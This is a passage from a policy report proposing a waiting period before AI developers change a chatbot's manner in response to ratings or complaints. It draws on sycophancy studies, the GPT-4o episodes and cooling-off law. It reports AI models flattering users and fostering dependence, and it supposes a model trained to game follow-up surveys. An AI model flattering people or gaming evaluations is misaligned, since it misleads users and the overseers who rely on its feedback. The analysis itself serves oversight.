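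Dependence is more troubling, because the chatbot can shape the later judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

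Cheng and colleagues measured these reactions soon after the conversations, so their results do not show what participants thought a month later. Time may not correct these reactions. If a chatbot persuades a man not to apologize to his brother, he never finds out whether an apology would have worked. He may take the silence that follows as confirmation that his brother was unreasonable. After a month he could think just as highly of the chatbot, and he would sincerely call that his considered view. By following the bad advice, he missed the evidence that might have changed his mind, much as the shopper with the $950 dishwasher never hears about the cheaper one.

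Attachment can also make a later judgment favor whatever a person has been using. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) studied 150 posts from the first two days after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78 percent expressed attachment to the model as something like a friend or partner, compared with 38 percent of the 76 English posts. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But more than 90 percent of the posts came from X, where English speakers may joke more. Nearly a third of the English posts fell into a leftover category that included many memes.

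Naito argues that once many users are attached to a model, developers and regulators find it politically and commercially difficult to change the model, even for safety. The posts show people grieving and protesting, but they do not measure this difficulty, because nobody asked whether users would accept a safety update or a new law. The argument is still plausible, and it suggests a drawback to waiting. If a developer leaves a flattering model in place while gathering considered opinions, some of those opinions will come from people who have grown attached to the model in the meantime, as participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment did. Naito recommends gradual rollouts, a short period in which users can have both versions, and measuring attachment before it becomes strong.

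### What users thought they had lost

People can be wrong about the cause of even a firm and lasting reaction. Many who campaigned for GPT-4o wrote that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 answers in total. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

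| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing when someone was in danger but worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. Both differences were largest in particular conversations. When a child disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

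Keeman and Keeman's results do not fully support their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy. The AI judge scored empathy as attunement to the user's feelings and validation of them, so a model could score highly without GPT-4o's humor or familiar turns of phrase. All three averages were close to 9, which left little room to detect a difference. The judge may also have rewarded sympathetic phrases that human readers find hollow. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini through the API, with short instructions to be warm and supportive, while most of the protesters were comparing GPT-4o with larger models inside ChatGPT.

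The users may therefore have been right that they had lost something they valued, but wrong about what it was. A developer that takes "less empathy" literally may train the model to express more sympathy, which on this evidence had not declined. Waiting would not correct the users' mistake, because a user who never sees the two models answer the same message cannot tell what changed. Nor would an adult who missed talking with GPT-4o learn how it had answered a child in danger. A developer can treat the complaint as good evidence that people are unhappy, and run its own comparison of the models to find the cause.

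### What makes a preference reflective

Forming a reflective preference takes time, information and thought, but time has no value of its own. As time passes, people may learn and think, but they may also forget, get used to things or persuade themselves to accept them. Whether a later opinion deserves more weight depends on what happened since the earlier one.

A later judgement can be mistaken because the person has adjusted to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms, without noticing, to fit the available options. A user who says after a month that she never much liked the old chatbot may have learned the new one's merits, or she may have changed her preference because the old one is gone. We can't tell which from what she says or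 when she says it.

Elster's discussion suggests a test, which is to make the old version available again. People who have learned that they prefer the new version should still prefer it, while those who had merely resigned themselves to it may switch back at once. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o was a poor test because free users could not choose the old model and paying users had to switch away from the default. A fairer test would let people use both versions for a while and then compare unlabeled answers, so that their choice did not depend on habit or on which model was easier to select.

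Hiding the labels treats loyalty to a particular model as a mistake. The user who called his chatbot Rui would probably disagree. A woman who prefers her old friend to a wittier stranger isn't misjudging their conversation, and someone might care about a particular chatbot in the same way after thinking hard about it. An unlabeled comparison measures which answers people like, but it can't settle whether they are right to care where the answers come from.

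Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a different way to separate the desires that represent a person from those that merely move her. It describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. A user who talks to a companion app every night and wishes she didn't is in a similar state. Her usage data records her desire to talk, and so would a rating in the middle of a pleasant conversation. A developer could learn about her wish to stop by asking her, on the first day as well as the thirtieth, whether she is glad to be using the app this much.

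Yet a person can also come to approve of a desire for bad reasons. After a year of praise from a chatbot, a user may want praise, be glad to want it, and regard candid critics as jealous. Asking for her considered opinion will not help if the praise has shaped that too. It might help to show her a blunt but fair review of a business plan that the chatbot called brilliant, which might take ten minutes to read, and then ask which kind of answer she wants in future. She may still choose praise, but she would have seen the alternative first.

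## Which features of the legal rules carry over to AI

A homeowner who cancels an order for new windows undoes only her own contract, but a developer that makes its chatbot warmer because some users asked for it changes the chatbot for everyone. Some features of cooling-off law therefore don't carry over to AI at all, though a few fit it better than they fit doorstep sales. The last column below is an inference, since lawmakers did not write these rules with chatbots in mind.

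| | Doorstep sale | Behavior revision | Does the legal feature carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reacts | The buyer | The few users who rate, post or quit | No |
| Who decides | The buyer | The developer | No |
| Who needs protection | The buyer | All users, and sometimes other people | Partly |
| Who applies the pressure | The seller | The chatbot when it flatters, users when they protest | Partly |
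| Who bears the cost of a delay | The buyer and the seller | Mostly users who go without an improvement | Poorly |
| What starts the clock | Signing in the US, usually delivery in the EU | Nothing at present | Yes, in the EU version |
| What happens if nobody acts | The sale stands | The old version stays in use | Yes, as in French mortgage offers |
| What is exempt | Urgent repairs, goods made to order and others | Nothing at present | Yes |

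### One buyer and millions of users

The law lets the homeowner cancel without giving a reason because the decision is hers. If she cancels an order for windows she would have liked, she bears most of the loss herself. A developer can't treat users' reactions as decisions of this kind, because users who click or post have no authority over anyone else's chatbot.

The campaigners are also few. When the campaign to keep GPT-4o began, ChatGPT had more than 100,000 weekly users for every account whose posts Wu collected. Many people who never posted may have agreed with the campaigners, but a developer cannot tell how many without asking a random sample of users.

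Even the campaigners had different reasons for wanting GPT-4o. Among the posts that gave a reason, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. (A post could give two reasons.) A new model with GPT-4o's manner might satisfy people who liked its style, but not those who missed a particular companion.

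Waiting does not settle disagreements between users. Suppose 60 of 100 users want a warmer chatbot on the first day and 40 don't, and two weeks later ten of the 60 have tired of the warmth. The developer now knows its users' reflective preferences, and they are evenly split. Cooling-off law doesn't address this problem because it deals with only one buyer at a time. The developer could count every user equally, give more weight to people who feel strongly, or offer separate settings, but waiting longer would not help it choose among these options.

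The comparison works much better for settings that affect one person. A ChatGPT user who turns up the warmth control is choosing for herself, like the homeowner. She can undo the change in seconds, so the app could make it without a waiting period and ask her two weeks later whether she wants to keep it.

### When the developer is the one under pressure

In a door-to-door sale, the seller pressures the buyer into agreeing. When users protest a change to an AI model, the developer is the one under pressure to give in. OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o about a day after removing it, while users were posting many angry messages on Reddit, so the company may have needed a cooling-off period more than its users did.

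Consumer law offers little support for this idea. Eidenmüller opposes withdrawal rights for businesses, except as an option in distance sales, because businesses are better informed than consumers and have experience with aggressive selling and time pressure. Since 2008, German law has given businesses fourteen days to withdraw from insurance contracts lasting more than a month, but he considers such extensions unjustified. Companies can also escape pressure more easily than homeowners. A homeowner may have to buy something to make a salesman leave, whereas OpenAI can decline to respond to Reddit users for two weeks.

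Still, experience with salesmen may not help much when thousands of people say that a company has taken away their friend. A published waiting rule would at least let the chief executive say on the first day that the company is testing a change and will announce the result on a set date. If the rule were law, a company that waited would also be less likely to lose customers to a rival that gave in at once.

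But public pressure can be right, and Altman conceded that it was right about the sudden removal of GPT-4o. His quick promise to bring the model back was also less rash than it seems. In the same message, which Willison preserved, he wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". This left the company free to withdraw the model again, which it did six months later.

### Costs, the clock and the default

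American law makes the seller pay most of the cost when a buyer changes their mind. A regulator could similarly make the developer pay for surveys and for running two versions side by side. But the main drawback of a delay would still fall on users, who would get worse answers for two weeks if the new version is better. A partial refund would not improve those answers, and free users have paid nothing to refund.

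The cooling-off period should start when some users get the new version, just as the EU's fourteen-day period generally starts when the goods arrive. Time that a finished version spends in-house should not count.

Reversing the default, so that a decision lapses unless someone confirms it, is easier for AI than for sales. Every satisfied buyer in a doorstep sale would have to write to the seller, while a developer could confirm a revision to a chatbot's behavior once for all users. Few good revisions would lapse because somebody forgot to confirm them. The greater risk is that the developer would routinely confirm everything.

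### A candidate rule

A brief search found no published proposal to make AI developers wait before acting on users' reactions. Google PAIR, which advises designers of AI products, comes close. It notes that looking at interactions over a longer period can sometimes reveal people's intent more accurately, but it sets no minimum period.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for a different purpose, to guard against runaway self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would not use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during that time. Häggström (2026) considers this measure far too weak in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

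The rule below is therefore this report's own, based on the legal designs and the evidence about ratings. Its time limits are guesses, as was the three-day period in the American rule.

1. The rule covers any change to a released chatbot's manner, such as its warmth, its readiness to agree or the length of its answers, if the developer makes the change because of ratings, usage data or complaints. New system prompts count as well as retraining.
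2. Before training on approving ratings, the developer waits 14 days, asks a random sample of the raters again, and adjusts the ratings to match the later answers.
3. The developer then gives the new version to a random trial group and keeps it from everyone else for at least 14 days, or 28 if it changes how warm or companionable the chatbot is. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, people were still getting used to a chatbot's warmth after two weeks.
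4. A comparison group keeps the old version. The developer surveys both groups on the first and last days, asks anyone who quits why, and tests both versions for accuracy and sycophancy.
5. The revision lapses at the end of the trial unless a named executive confirms it and publishes the results, along with any objections from the company's own testers.
6. The developer may act at once to stop serious harm, repair a technical fault, or return to a version that was in general use within the past 90 days. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless it has passed a trial by then. Settings that users choose for themselves are exempt.
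7. Nobody can waive the wait. A user who did so would be waiving it for other people, and a developer in a hurry is one of the parties the rule is meant to restrain. The developer logs every change, and an outside auditor can inspect the log and the survey answers.

The rule requires much more work from a developer than a cooling-off law requires from a seller. Most of the extra work is gathering evidence.

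### Praise can wait longer than complaints

People who click thumbs-up already have answers they like, so nobody is worse off than before if the developer waits two weeks before training the chatbot to give more such answers. But a mistake in that training is hard to notice afterward, because the chatbot has become better at pleasing the people who would have to complain.

Asking users again later could change what the chatbot learns. Suppose users gave 1,000 thumbs-up to flattering answers and 800 to an equal number of candid ones. Two weeks later, 60 percent of a sample of these users stand by their approval of the flattering answers, compared with 90 percent for the candid ones. Scaling the original counts by these percentages gives the flattering answers 600 approvals and the candid ones 720, so training would now favor candor.

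Delay may prolong the problems people complain about, but the rule lets the developer immediately reply to complaints, repair a fault or restore an earlier version. The developer has to wait only before giving the AI a new manner for everyone in order to satisfy those who complained. This kind of change is also the most likely to overcorrect, as happened with ChatGPT's use of people's names.

Returning to a recent version needs no trial because the public has already used that version. This doesn't hold if the old version had a serious fault, or if so much time has passed that people have built their routines around its successor. The 90-day limit roughly addresses the second problem, but serious faults need separate safeguards.

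### What to find out during the wait

A follow-up survey is most useful after people have had a chance to check or use the answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that tries to find that moment. It asks for a rating after a conversation with a chatbot about a subject such as shopping, travel or homework. It asks for a second rating when it detects an email on the same subject whose wording overlaps closely with the conversation. An email confirming a hotel booking, for example, suggests that the user has acted on travel advice.

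Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. In interviews, participants mostly said they changed their minds because they had tried the advice, checked it elsewhere or been reminded of it, rather than just because time had passed. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

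The evidence is weak. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and only barely (p = 0.045). With five tests, one such result could easily be chance. But the method suggests improving the candidate rule by asking some people as soon as they have used an answer, instead of waiting for the last day. Two weeks would often be long enough for everyday tasks.

People who never see the outcome are poor judges of it, even when they are polite and sincere. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated a small language model that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one test, it handled customer-service requests from simulated customers who could see the conversation but not whether the model had done what they asked. A second model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80 percent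 of the attempts it picked for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the first model.

In another test, which involved online shopping, customers knew the outcome but were often polite about failure. An early version of the reaction-reader mistook their politeness for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five runs close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but it accepted so few examples that performance then faded. By day 60, the model did no better than one that judged its own work.

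The models were very small and the customers were artificial, so the numbers will not transfer to ChatGPT, but the failures suggest two precautions for a waiting rule. A developer should record whether each person it surveys knows how the advice turned out, and give little weight to thanks from those who don't. It should also check how much usable feedback remains after this filtering, because a chatbot that learns from too few examples can get worse too.

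The trial doesn't need to expose many people. To detect a difference of two percentage points in approval, a developer needs answers from about 10,000 people in each group. If one person in five responds, the developer has to give the new version to 50,000 people, which is less than 0.01 percent of the weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025. The people who respond may differ from those who don't, and a larger trial would not correct that.

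### The rule applied to GPT-4o

The candidate rule would have treated OpenAI's decisions in 2025 very differently from one another:

| What OpenAI did | Under the candidate rule |
|---|---|
| April 24: began releasing the flattering update | Trial first, with general release on May 8 at the earliest |
| April 27: edited the system prompt | Allowed at once, to stop serious harm |
| April 28: started the rollback | Allowed at once, as a return to a recent version |
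| August 7: removed GPT-4o | Not covered |
| August 8 to 12: promised and restored GPT-4o | Allowed at once, with safeguards for known faults |
| November: released GPT-5.1, which complaints had helped to shape | Trial of 28 days, if the new model was warmer |

The rule covers the April update because its reward signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The May 8 date is based on the assumptions that the trial would have started on April 24 and that OpenAI had already gone back to the raters before training.

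The trial might not have stopped the update. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and another small group might have kept liking it for two weeks. The public noticed the flattery within days partly because so many people were trying the model and posting the silliest examples. The required sycophancy test would have been more likely to catch the problem. An executive would also have had to publish the testers' doubts along with the decision to launch, and OpenAI, which overruled the testers in private, might have hesitated to do so publicly.

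The rule would not have slowed OpenAI's response after the launch. The rollback restored a version people had been using a few days earlier, so it would not have had to wait. The edited system prompt was new and would have needed the exception for serious harm, which OpenAI could reasonably have claimed because the chatbot was urging impulsive actions.

A rule about changes prompted by users' reactions would not have stopped OpenAI from removing GPT-4o on August 7. One aim of GPT-5, as Willison explains, was to replace a confusing menu of models with automatic selection, and OpenAI was not responding to users' dislike of GPT-4o. Advance notice of the kind that Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive requires would have helped GPT-4o's users more.

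Restoring GPT-4o would have needed no wait, since it had been the default until that week. But shortly before the launch, in a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If the rule denied the exemption to every version with a serious fault, people who relied on GPT-4o for harmless work would have lost it for weeks. Ignoring such faults, though, would let a developer bring back a dangerous model because it was popular. Allowing the return but requiring safeguards is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI later did something similar by switching models during sensitive conversations.

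GPT-5.1 came out three months after the protest, so OpenAI had far more than 28 days to ask the protesters again and to test the new manner on a random group of users. OpenAI did not say in its retirement notice for GPT-4o whether it had done either.

### How a developer could game the rule

No developer has worked under such a rule, so how one might evade it can also only be inferred. The easiest way would be to give a different reason for the change. For instance, OpenAI could have presented the April update as an improvement to ChatGPT's memory. An auditor would then have to judge the company's motives, which is much harder than checking what it changed.

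Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, suggest a way to avoid the question of motive. They propose that three kinds of change should create duties for developers, whatever the reason for them:

- A large enough shift in what the model can do, or in what it refuses to do, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
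- Any change to a component around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing between models, would require an entry in a disclosure log.

Abraham and Bucknall designed these triggers for disclosure and testing, not for waiting periods. A waiting rule could still use drift in the chatbot's manner as a trigger, and would then have also covered the removal of GPT-4o. But it would delay many improvements unrelated to users' moods.

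A developer could stay below any threshold by splitting a large change into small ones. If the rule applied only when a warmth score moved by at least 5 points, five changes of 2 points each would add up to 10 without triggering it. The auditor should measure the total change since the last version that passed a trial. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the April update, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

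A developer could also change the chatbot without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none let outsiders verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety tests. Seven of the companies also ran a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed exactly which version the chatbot was using. DeepSeek kept the same model name through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine companies had terms that either banned benchmarking or could discourage it. One person scored the companies, although another checked the evidence behind the scores.

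Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor who has noted the code can later check whether the deployment has changed. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Without such records and protection, a developer could announce a 14-day trial and release the new version to everyone on the third day, and outsiders might struggle to prove it.

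A developer can observe the waiting period and still manipulate the trials by testing many versions at once and releasing whichever scores best. Suppose ten new versions are exactly as good as the current one, and each version's approval rating has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of the ten ratings will, on average, be about 3 points above that version's true level by chance. The developer should have to register every trial in advance, publish all the results, and test the highest-scoring version again on new people.

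It could also train the chatbot to do well in the later survey. A model might learn to remind users how helpful it had been just before the developer surveyed them, or to give advice whose faults take longer than two weeks to appear. Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may tune their models to any fixed set of tests while letting behavior change in ways the tests don't cover. Changing the tests regularly and keeping some private would make this harder, though Abraham and Bucknall don't expect it to solve the problem.

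A company could also abuse the exceptions by describing a change that saves it money as an emergency safety measure, which is why emergency changes lapse after 30 days without a trial. It could also use the waiting period as an excuse for ignoring complaints, for example by making its chatbot cheaper to run but noticeably worse, then telling customers that it has to wait two weeks before doing anything. The exception for rollbacks removes that excuse, because the company can restore the old version the same day.
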